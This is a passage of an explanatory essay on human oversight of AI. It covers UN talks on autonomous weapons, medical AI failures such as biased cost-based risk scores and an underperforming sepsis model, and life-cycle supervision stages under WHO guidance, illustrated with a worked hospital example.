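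The group adopted a final text by consensus a few days later, after the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes. The text still requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and the chair said that it specifies how people exercise them. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group removed references to ethics, to design and development, and to whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. RBC-Ukraine adds that the US and Russian delegations removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike.

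The remaining words can be applied in very different ways. Before the group adopted the text, Türkiye stated for the record that the text shouldn't be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, the commander could send out the tank-hunting drone and approve nothing further. Being unable to predict what the drone will do may matter more than being unable to veto it, because she can set useful limits only if she knows how the drone behaves within them.

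In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The committee had approved a similar resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution that December and normally votes on the committee's texts at the end of the year. Its resolutions on the subject don't bind states.

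The weapons convention's review conference in Geneva the following month ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the parties gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that any party can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia's objections prevented a stronger mandate, and that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement.

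UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The outcome is formal progress, since states had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but it doesn't oblige any army to change what it does before 2028.

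Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. No single state could then block the text, but the largest producers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out. Such a treaty can also lose members that feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban because of the danger from Russia.

### Nuclear weapons

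On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later concluded that the system's satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

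Petrov later said that he had been far from certain, and a different officer might have reported an attack. The incident shows the value of having someone who can ask whether a warning makes sense, which is a separate question from whether the equipment is working. But one lucky outcome can't show that people generally handle such alarms well.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't binding and has no way to check compliance, but neither country gives up much by following it, because a leader gains little from letting software launch a nuclear war, except perhaps guaranteed retaliation if an enemy kills the leadership first.

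The promise would not necessarily protect the job Petrov did. He couldn't launch anything himself, but the people who could would have relied on his judgement. If software had replaced him and reported five incoming missiles with 99% confidence, a human leader would still have made the final decision, but with much less reason to doubt the warning. Geiss says AI is already replacing human judgement in the nuclear field too.

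Governments have found it harder to agree on this wider use of AI. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia, the two countries with the most nuclear weapons, opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

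## Why is supervision at the moment of decision not enough?

Petrov could judge that an attack with five missiles made little sense, but he couldn't know from a single warning how often the satellites mistook sunlight for a launch. Someone had to compare many warnings with what had really happened to find that out. Many errors in AI systems are also hard to see in a single case, because each output looks reasonable on its own and the error appears only when someone looks at hundreds of cases together.

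An AI system may predict the wrong thing, work badly in a new place, get worse over time, or pass over people so that no reviewer ever sees them. Someone reviewing individual cases can't correct these errors, because she never has the evidence in front of her. That would be true even if every reviewer were alert, well trained and free to disagree, so the problem is more basic than Green's complaint that people oversee algorithms badly.

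### The wrong target

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients.

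The algorithm gave every patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward the top 3% for the programme. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who looked at information from their records and considered enrolling them. The algorithm didn't use race, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

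The provider had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, since sicker patients usually cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care, so predicted cost understated how ill they were. To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those near the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

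A doctor who looked at one of these patients couldn't see that the score was too low, because she didn't know what score an equally ill White patient would have received. She could see that her patient was ill and enrol her despite the score, but in practice this corrected very little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. These simulations leave out some of the eligibility rules, so doctors may not have been free to enrol everyone they wanted.

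Changing the target had a much larger effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different targets, and compared the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
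| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

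Doctors could not have made that correction by overriding scores, but an auditor could have missed the error too, because a test of whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately would have found almost nothing wrong. Predicting cost also made some sense, since health systems run these programmes partly to save money. Someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, ideally before the hospital scored any patients.

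### A new hospital

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

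Wong, Otles and colleagues measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

Doctors could have noticed part of this problem. Only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so anyone who followed up a few dozen alerts would have learned to doubt them. The missed cases were much harder to notice. When the model misses a patient, there is no alert to question, and a doctor who diagnoses sepsis herself has little reason to look up what the model predicted. Even if she does, a single miss doesn't show that the model is bad, because good models also miss some patients.

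The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes partly from how Epic defined sepsis, as well as from any failure to transfer to a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition he considered imprecise.

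*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on transfer. It applied one definition of sepsis at four US health systems, and the original model's scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in earlier validations varied even more, from 0.47 to 0.83.

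Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients' records. Epic also wanted to address criticisms of the first version, which had used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 and outperformed the old one at all four sites. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, but more than 100 were still using the original.

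Even after tuning, an alert setting that suits one hospital may not suit another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, its doctors would receive fewer alerts and the model would miss more sepsis cases, but no individual score would look wrong to them.

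Other medical AI has similar problems. Toma and Yusupov cite a review in which most radiology algorithms performed at least somewhat worse on data from outside the site where they were developed. They also describe software for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays that relied on incidental features of the images instead of signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. The software could still have been right about an individual patient, so a radiologist who agreed with its answer would have had no reason to suspect that it was relying on the wrong features.

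### Changes after release

A system that works well in a hospital can get worse even if nobody changes the software. This is called drift, and it happens because the patients, the data or medical practice have changed since developers trained the system.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off sepsis alerts from the original Epic model. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and that the model was raising spurious alerts. The validation at Michigan used records from before the pandemic, so a hospital that had read it would still have needed to check the model again. A doctor could dismiss a false alert about a feverish, breathless patient, but that would not have prevented the next one. The hospital had to look at the alerts as a whole before it could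 decide to stop them.

A tool can also cause drift by changing what doctors do. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture for a patient she would otherwise have watched. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as having a suspected infection if a doctor had ordered both, so the alert could help get the patient recorded as a sepsis case, and the model's prediction would then count as correct. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals switched to the new version, which is reassuring, but they say there is no standard solution to this kind of drift. The doctor can hardly detect it from the bedside, since her own orders are part of the cause.

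### People the system never flags

The clearest limit on case-level review is that reviewers see only the cases sent to them. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients below the 55th percentile weren't referred to a doctor for the programme. A seriously ill woman might have scored at the 50th percentile because she had rarely been able to see a specialist and her care had therefore cost little. Her doctor might have overridden the score at once, but the system would not have sent it to him for review.

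Reviewers who see only the cases a tool flags will miss people who need help, even if they judge every case correctly. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people need help, and the tool flags 1,000 people, including 300 of the 500. The reviewers will help those 300 and dismiss 700 false alarms, but the other 200 people who need help will get none. To discover this, someone has to check the 9,000 people the tool didn't flag. A random sample of 450 of them would contain about ten who needed help.

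Leaving out cases can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The new Epic model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until the results of a common blood test arrive. At Michigan, about 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition before the model could score them reliably, and Wong, Currey and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. An alert setting that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases.

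Even that total leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody ever recognised or treated, because the definition of sepsis covers only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. Finding the missing patients would require doctors to read the records of people who were never treated for sepsis, including some who died.

An AI system's failure to flag someone does less harm when people are checking on that person anyway. Nurses and doctors see hospital patients whether or not the software raises an alert, and in the 2021 validation, only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients the model identified hadn't received timely antibiotics. But if a care programme passes over a sick person at home, she may have nobody checking on her.

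### Forty cases or four thousand

Patterns in an AI tool's misses are hard for one reviewer to see, even when she learns about every miss. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cases of a disease in one group of patients and 5% in another, and a clinician sees 40 patients with the disease from each group in a year. She should expect 4 misses in the first group and 2 in the second. That difference is poor evidence of a problem, because a gap of two or more would still appear in about half of all years if the tool missed 7.5% in both groups.

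With 4,000 patients from each group, the expected numbers of errors are 400 and 200. If the tool worked equally well for both groups, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 50, so a gap of 200 would leave little doubt that it does not. The analyst therefore has enough cases to detect the difference, but the clinician using the same tool does not.

By the usual statistical standard, an investigator would need about 430 patients from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The clinician would need almost 11 years to see that many, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced the tool. Eleven clinicians could reach that number in a year if the hospital combined their records. But a small hospital that treats only 40 patients a year from one group would also need almost 11 years, unless the provider or a regulator combined data from many hospitals.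 For a very small group or a very rare disease, even national records may not be enough.

### What checks made in advance miss

Supervision at other stages has the opposite weakness, because it deals with groups of patients and can't foresee every case. Michigan can learn from the validation of the new Epic model that many patients with sepsis will have no reliable score in their first hour, but not which patients these will be. A nurse who notices that a new patient is confused and breathing fast may be able to identify one of them.

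If staff correct more errors than they introduce when they override the software, the nurse and the analyst complement each other. The analyst can discover that the software fails for a whole group, and the nurse can act before the analyst has enough cases to detect the failure.

### When is an early check worth the delay?

Checking a tool before using it takes time, and patients the tool would have saved can die in the meantime. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new tool would prevent 10 deaths a month across a group of hospitals, and a 20% chance that it would cause 15. The hospitals can start using it now, or first spend three months on a test that will show which is true. The table gives the average number of deaths prevented over two years.

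| What the hospitals do | Deaths prevented, on average |
|---|---|
| Test for three months, then use the tool only if it helps | 168 |
| Start now, and never notice if it does harm | 120 |
| Start now, and stop after four months if it does harm | 180 |

Testing first is better than starting now only if the hospitals would take more than eight months to notice the harm. Early checks are therefore most valuable for the errors that are hardest to see case by case, since those can continue for years. If staff would quickly notice that a tool was failing, the hospitals have a good argument for starting sooner and watching closely.

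The figures are invented, and a real test could give the wrong answer. Hospitals can reduce the delay by running a new tool in the background while staff work as before, but this is harder once they depend on a tool. The four health systems couldn't silence both versions of the Epic model for a fairer comparison, because they relied on the alerts to care for patients.

The argument for supervision across the life cycle proves only that case-level review can't be enough where these errors are possible. Other checks may miss the errors too, and finding them doesn't settle what to do about them. Suppose a hospital discovers that its tool has missed 400 cases in one group and 200 in the other. If doctors working alone would miss 12% in both groups, switching the tool off would leave both groups worse off. The hospital could make the tool more sensitive for the first group, but more patients in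 that group would then have false alarms and unnecessary treatment. Better data would show how many more false alarms to expect for each extra case detected. The hospital, and preferably its patients too, would still have to decide how many are acceptable.

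## What has to be supervised at each stage of the life cycle?

WHO calls supervision throughout a tool's life "human warranty". Section 5.4 of its 2021 guidance on AI for health describes this as setting points of human supervision upstream and downstream of the algorithm. People check the tool before it produces any output about a patient, for example by reviewing the training data, and afterwards, for example by counting its mistakes each month. Health professionals, patients and designers should choose the points together, and a regulator or similar authority should ultimately validate their work.

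WHO doesn't list the points to supervise, so a hospital could claim to offer a human warranty after choosing two easy ones. A fuller list would depend on the tool.

Suppose a hospital's nurses wake every ward patient at 2 a.m. to measure their pulse, breathing and blood pressure. Most patients are fine and would rather sleep. A firm offers software that predicts each evening which patients will stay stable until morning. The nurse in charge reviews the list at 10 p.m., and the patients she approves are left to sleep until 6 a.m. If a prediction is wrong, a patient could die, because nobody may notice for hours that the patient has started to bleed or is barely breathing.

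The three groups would probably want this software supervised at different points. A designer might worry about which patients are missing from the training data. A nurse would know that at 10 p.m. she is handing out medicines and has no time to read a list. A patient might want someone to tell her that nobody will check on her that night, so she can keep the call button within reach.

| Stage | Who supervises | Question | Evidence | Power |
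|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on AI | Hospital board, with nurses and patients | Would something simpler work as well? | What the 2 a.m. checks find now | Refuse |
| Data and design | Provider and ethics committee | Does it predict the right thing, from the right patients? | Description of the data and target | Send back |
| Validation | Regulator and independent researchers | Does it work on new patients, and do they benefit? | Tests elsewhere, trials | Refuse or restrict |
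| Procurement | Hospital's buyers and clinicians | Can we check it, and can we stop? | Test results, draft contract | Refuse or set conditions |
| Introduction | Clinical lead | Does it work here? | Trial run in the background | Delay or restrict |
| Daily use | Nurse in charge | Is it right about this patient? | The patient and her chart | Override |
| Monitoring | Safety committee | Is it still safe? | Monthly count of unsafe nights | Suspend |
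| Updates | Regulator, provider and hospital | Is the new version at least as safe? | Comparison of both versions | Reject the update |
| Withdrawal | Hospital board | Is it still worth using? | Results, costs and alternatives | Retire |

### Deciding whether to use AI

Under section 5.6 of the 2021 guidance, an institution should start from a health need and then look for a technology that suits it. The need here is real, because if 100 patients a night could safely skip a five-minute check, they would sleep better and the nurses would gain about eight hours for sicker patients.

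The board should then ask whether it needs AI to achieve this. Nurses could instead skip the check for anyone whose last three readings were normal. If that rule spared 80 patients as safely as the software spares 100, the software would let only 20 more patients sleep. Such a result wouldn't be surprising, because WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) points out that when researchers test machine learning on old records, it may do little better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

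Privacy International's *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance* praises the 2021 guidance, which the campaign group had reviewed at WHO's request, as thorough, but argues that there is more to do to challenge the assumption that AI will necessarily bring benefits. This criticism matters most at this stage, because refusing the software is easiest before the hospital has spent money and staff have rearranged their work around it. Under the UN system's principles, the UN's own organisations must likewise be able to justify each use of AI as necessary and proportionate.

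### Data and design

The provider has to choose what the software should predict. The software should be trained to predict a patient's 2 a.m. readings rather than whether the patient will need the emergency team overnight. Emergency calls are an obvious choice because hospitals record every one, but nurses' 2 a.m. checks prevent some of them. If a nurse found a patient barely breathing and treated him in time, the record would show a night without an emergency. Software trained on such records could learn that patients like him are safe to leave alone. A night nurse may notice this problem before an engineer does, which is a good reason to include one in the discussion.

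In its 2023 document on regulatory considerations, WHO asks developers to record a tool's intended use, how they chose their data and which patients the data cover, so that outsiders can trace how they built it. Developers should also record whether any of the data are synthetic, that is, generated by an AI model to resemble real records. WHO quotes researchers who warn that if synthetic data lose the relationships between variables, a model may underestimate the risks to vulnerable patients. If the sleep software's data lost the link between strong painkillers and slow breathing, the result could be fatal.

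If researchers develop the software in a study with patients, a research ethics committee normally has to approve the study first. These committees can refuse a study or send it back, but WHO doubts that they are well placed to supervise AI. They review a study before it begins, whereas problems such as bias often emerge later. They are supposed to review it again at regular intervals, but often don't because they lack the resources. This matters more for AI than for drugs, because a drug can take a decade or longer to develop, while AI research can lead to a commercial product in as little as 12 months.

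Committees may also miss important questions. WHO describes a study that aimed to detect depression from the voices of 25 adolescents, all already diagnosed with depression or a related disorder. The committee asked who would own the diagnostic tool, what would happen to the recordings and what the university had agreed with the company analysing them. WHO suggests that the committee could also have asked what evidence supported the idea, whether 25 participants were enough and whether the results would apply to anyone else. These omissions seem serious, because without recordings of healthy teenagers the researchers could hardly have shown that the software could tell who was depressed.

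Many projects never reach a committee. A company may regard its tests as product improvement rather than research on people, and the committee may agree. The members of many committees are volunteers, so sending them every such project could lead to more box-ticking instead of better review. WHO therefore wants to share the work among researchers, funders, journals, regulators and the data access committees that decide who may use a data set. But each may assume that another has checked. A funder could reduce that risk by withholding the last part of a grant until a named reviewer has examined the finished software.

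### Validation

A provider can test software on records set aside from its own data, or on records from other hospitals. Neither test shows what happens when nurses act on the predictions. WHO says developers often run no further tests, and cites a count of only 65 randomised trials of medical AI published between 2020 and 2022.

A trial can show that accurate predictions are of little use. In one that WHO cites, a system predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, but deaths and the length of hospital stays didn't change. The sleep software could fail in the same way if its predictions were accurate but nurses checking the next bed still woke patients. A trial should therefore measure how long patients sleep as well as how many come to harm.

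Suppose the provider reports that its system classed patients as stable on 500 nights and none of them got into trouble. This result would still occur about 5% of the time if the true rate of trouble were 6 per 1,000. If the hospital will accept at most 2 per 1,000, it needs about 1,500 nights without trouble to be equally confident that the rate is no higher. It should also ask how the provider chose the patients, because WHO warns that researchers may select people who resemble those in the training data, which makes success more likely.

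In its 2023 document, WHO suggests that regulators should base the evidence they demand on a tool's risk, and require randomised trials for the riskiest tools. A regulator can then refuse the sleep software or authorise it only for certain patients. But a provider might avoid this review by selling the software as a scheduling aid. According to WHO, ethics committees are unlikely to review research on tools for health-care administration, and no other mechanism yet provides ethical oversight of it. The hospital may then be the first independent body to examine the evidence.

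### Procurement

A hospital has the most influence over a provider just before it signs the contract. It can insist on a log of every prediction, advance notice of every update, and the right to publish the software's errors. It should also stop paying while the software is suspended, since a committee will hesitate to suspend something that still costs the full fee. WHO adds that a health system could refuse a tool if its researchers never consulted the people who would use it.

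These safeguards work only if the hospital makes a purchase. In early 2024 one of the largest vendors of electronic health records said it was developing 60 uses of AI in clinical care over a 12-month period. WHO quotes the vendor as saying that it puts AI directly into staff's workflow. A new tool may therefore arrive as an extra button in software the hospital bought years ago. The hospital should treat switching on such a feature as a purchase and ask for the same evidence.

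### Introduction at a site

Before anyone relies on the software, the hospital can run it in the background for two months while the nurses continue to wake everyone. It is important to hide the predictions from the nurses. WHO reports that when researchers proposed testing a tool that identifies microbes in microscope images, the ethics committee asked how they would keep anyone from basing clinical decisions on it during the research.

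Suppose the hospital counts an "unsafe night" whenever a patient the software classed as stable needs emergency care or has a dangerous reading by 6 a.m.

| Patients classed as stable | Patient-nights | Unsafe nights | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a pump that delivers opioid painkillers | 600 | 12 | 20 |
| All others | 6,000 | 12 | 2 |

Opioids can slow a patient's breathing, so the clinical lead restricts the software to patients who aren't on a pump. Their rate of unsafe nights only just meets the hospital's limit of 2 per 1,000. Because there were so few unsafe nights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.5 per 1,000. The hospital could extend the trial run, or start using the software and watch closely. WHO's 2023 document recommends considering more intense monitoring of high-risk tools after release.

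The hospital should also decide what to do with the eight hours of nursing time. If it cuts the night shift by eight hours as soon as the software goes live, nobody will be available to resume the checks when the software fails.

### Daily use

The nurse in charge supervises individual predictions. She might keep a patient on the 2 a.m. list because his daughter says he isn't himself, which the software can't take into account. Section 5.4 makes people responsible for using a tool only under suitable conditions, so the nurse also has to know about the rule on opioid pumps.

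She may still be unable to apply it if a doctor starts a pump at 11 p.m., because she has already approved the list by then. It would be safer for the prescribing system to put the patient back on the 2 a.m. list after every new pump order than for the hospital to rely on her to remember. Her overrides and the reasons for them should go to the safety committee.

### Monitoring and suspension

The hospital should decide what will trigger suspension before the software goes live, when nobody has a result to defend. With about 3,000 patient-nights a month and a rate of 2 unsafe nights per 1,000, it would expect about 6 unsafe nights a month. Some months will have more by chance, so suspending the software at 7 would be hasty. The table shows how three possible limits would perform.

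| Suspend if unsafe nights in a month reach | Chance of suspending if the risk is unchanged | Chance of suspending if the risk has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15% | 84% |
| 12 | 2% | 54% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 23% |

With a limit of 12, chance alone would trigger a suspension about once in four years. If the risk doubled, the hospital would have a 90% chance of suspending the software within three months. With a limit of 9, the hospital would usually detect the doubling in the first month, but it would also suspend software that was working properly nearly twice a year.

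The right limit depends on what happens during a suspension. Here, patients lose some sleep and nurses lose eight hours a night, so the hospital can tolerate false alarms and might reasonably prefer a limit of 9. The limit should be higher if suspending a tool would leave patients with no care at all.

Reaching the limit should suspend the software automatically. The safety committee would then decide whether to restart it, and would need to know why the number had risen. If suspension were left to the committee, its members would be tempted to explain away 12 unsafe nights as a bad month.

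A monthly count is too slow for some events. If a patient dies after the software classed her as stable, someone should investigate immediately, even if hers was the only unsafe night that month. The UN system's principles similarly require UN organisations to investigate any harm and respond to it. Organisations must also monitor the intended and unintended effects of their AI systems, have arrangements for audit and impact assessment, and protect whistle-blowers. The principles don't specify who should investigate or how quickly. A UN field hospital that used the sleep software would be wise to appoint an investigator who had no part in buying it.

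### Updates

In the second year, the provider retrains the software on newer records. The new version may be better on average but worse for some patients, so somebody has to check it. Patients might wait months for an improvement if a regulator reviewed every significant change from scratch, but without any review, the hospital could end up using software that no regulator had examined.

The United States has allowed a compromise since December 2022, when the law first let its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a plan for future changes along with a medical device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI, the provider should describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the provider can release changes that follow it without asking the FDA again.

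For the sleep software, the plan might let the manufacturer release a retrained version once a year, but only if that version has no more than 2 unsafe nights per 1,000 in any age group. The plan wouldn't cover a version for children if the FDA had authorised the software only for adults.

Such a plan commits the provider to a test before it knows the result, so it can't choose a flattering one afterwards. But the provider still runs the test, and a version that passes on data from 20 hospitals may be worse at one of them. The hospital can check for this by running both versions side by side for a month. If their outputs differ for five patients a night, staff will have about 150 cases to examine instead of thousands. The hospital should also recalculate its suspension limit, because the expected number of unsafe nights may no longer be 6 a month.

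Some changes come from companies that the hospital has never dealt with. Suppose the provider adds a written summary for the morning shift, produced by a general-purpose large multi-modal model. WHO's guidance on these models, first issued in January 2024 and reissued in 2025, describes such products as the result of a chain of decisions by different organisations. It distinguishes the developer, which builds the general model, from the provider, which turns it into a health-care product, and the deployer, here the hospital.

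If the developer alters its model, the morning summaries might start leaving out abnormal readings, even though neither the provider nor the hospital has changed anything. The hospital cannot test the general model, but it can require the provider to keep using a fixed version or to retest the summaries after every change. For models in large-scale use, WHO wants governments to require independent audits after release, with published results that show the effects on users by characteristics such as age or disability.

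### Withdrawal

Section 5.6 of the 2021 guidance requires institutions to act when a technology is ineffective or causes dissatisfaction. They must have a process for resolving the problem, which may include ending its use. Because dissatisfaction counts, the duty applies even if the software is safe. Suppose the nurse in charge of each of 20 wards spends 15 minutes checking the list. The checks take five of the eight hours the software saves, leaving three. If the simple rule about normal readings would save six hours and need no checking, the board should retire the software.

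Before retiring a tool, the hospital must have enough night staff to resume the checks. Nurses who joined after the software arrived may never have done a full round. If the hospital found a fault, it should tell the regulator and other users. It should also keep the logs. Section 5.4 says that people harmed by such decisions should have access to redress, including compensation and a guarantee that the harm won't happen again, and a family would struggle to get either if the hospital had deleted the only record of why nobody checked on their mother.

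A provider may also stop supporting a tool that is still in use. WHO warns that health systems can come to depend on large multi-modal models that nobody maintains, or that developers update only for use in high-income countries. A hospital in a poorer country could then have to withdraw a tool that still works well elsewhere.

### How far have countries got?

Many countries started using medical AI before arranging to supervise it. In November 2025, WHO's regional office for Europe published a survey answered by 50 of the region's 53 member states, some of which are in Central Asia. AI already assisted with diagnosis in 32 of the countries surveyed, and 25 had introduced chatbots for patients. Only 4 had a national strategy for AI in health, and 7 more were preparing one. Fewer than 10% had standards that settle who is liable when such AI causes harm.

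These figures describe national policies, so they don't show how well individual hospitals check their tools. A hospital can monitor its software without a national strategy. But it can't decide by itself who is liable for an error, and 43 of the 50 countries named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using AI. A hospital that doesn't know whether it or the provider would have to pay for an error may also be reluctant to make it public.

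### Can poorer health systems afford it?

In the same survey, 39 countries said cost was a barrier to AI. Poorer regions have much less money to use it, let alone supervise it. A district hospital might have one nurse for 60 patients at night. She can't wake them all at 2 a.m., so software that picked out the ten at greatest risk could save lives. If the hospital first had to pay for a trial, a safety committee and a two-month run in the background, it might never get the software.

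This is a serious objection, but unsupervised software is also more likely to fail in such a hospital. According to WHO, organisations in North America, Europe and East Asia fund, design and lead most AI research. If a tool has not been tested in poorer countries, WHO says the main concern should be to avoid introducing it beyond the populations in which it was tested. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many patients until someone paid for tests in their countries. WHO also wants to reduce this exclusion over time through equal partnerships with local researchers and more support from funders.

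Some supervision, such as counting unsafe nights, takes only a notebook and a few minutes each morning. Collecting enough cases is harder for small hospitals. A hospital that used the sleep software for ten patients a night would expect an unsafe night only about once every seven weeks, so it would have to pool its counts with those of other hospitals, for example through the health ministry.

Countries can also share the more expensive work. BioDiritto notes that WHO encourages governments to strengthen their regulators and cooperate on consistent safety standards. A small country could reasonably accept another regulator's review of the software's design and spend its own money on testing whether the software works locally.

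AI may be less help with the supervision itself. WHO cites a study of four language models as assistants to ethics committees. With suitable prompts, the models gave appropriate information about informed consent, but they were weaker at identifying risks to participants, which is where an overstretched committee needs the most help. WHO also warns of automation bias among committee members, especially in countries where committees are still building up their skills.

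Section 5.6 says institutions should introduce AI only if they can fully integrate and sustain it. It also says that under-resourced health systems too often leave new technology unused, unrepaired or out of date, which wastes money that could have paid for proven treatments. A donor who gives a hospital free software should therefore also pay for monitoring and updates. If nobody will pay for these, the hospital may do better to spend its own money on another nurse.

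A poor hospital could reasonably accept more errors than a rich one before it suspends the software. During a suspension, nurses in the rich hospital would check every patient, but most patients in the poor hospital would go unchecked. The local health ministry, hospital and patients can justify a higher error limit on those grounds. The same argument doesn't justify a foreign company that chooses a poor hospital to test unproven software because nobody there is likely to stop it. WHO calls that practice "ethics dumping" and asks researchers, ethics committees and journals to identify and discourage it.

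## What does a person need in order to override an AI system in time?

An override prevents harm only if someone notices the error, decides what to do and acts before the decision takes effect. Suppose a benefits agency's software proposes each day whether to continue, cut or stop payments to 1,200 claimants, and the agency sends its instructions to the bank at 5 p.m. A reviewer who spots a mistake after that can only start a correction.

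What the reviewer needs depends on what the agency wants from her. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding aims. In a handover, the reviewer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, so she must be able to do the whole job. In error detection, she finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she and the system together do better than either would alone, so she must also avoid overriding good outputs.

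### A control that works

A reviewer's override control may have no effect, for example because a stop button is broken or because the organisation routinely ignores what its overseers do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such controls "pseudo-options".

The benefits agency could create a pseudo-option by accident if its payment system copied the software's proposals at 2 p.m. The screen would still confirm each rejection that reviewers entered after that, but the claimants would lose their money anyway. To find faults like this, the agency could reject a few test cases at different hours and follow each one through to the bank.

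How much power a person needs depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

Without the power to prevent a harm, they argue, a person isn't morally responsible for preventing it. Overseers seem to feel this too. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash. If they really had no choice, they were right to see a weaker link. But a reviewer who learns that her overrides have no effect will probably also stop reading the files, and she may not start again when the agency fixes the problem.

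### Information, and when to show it

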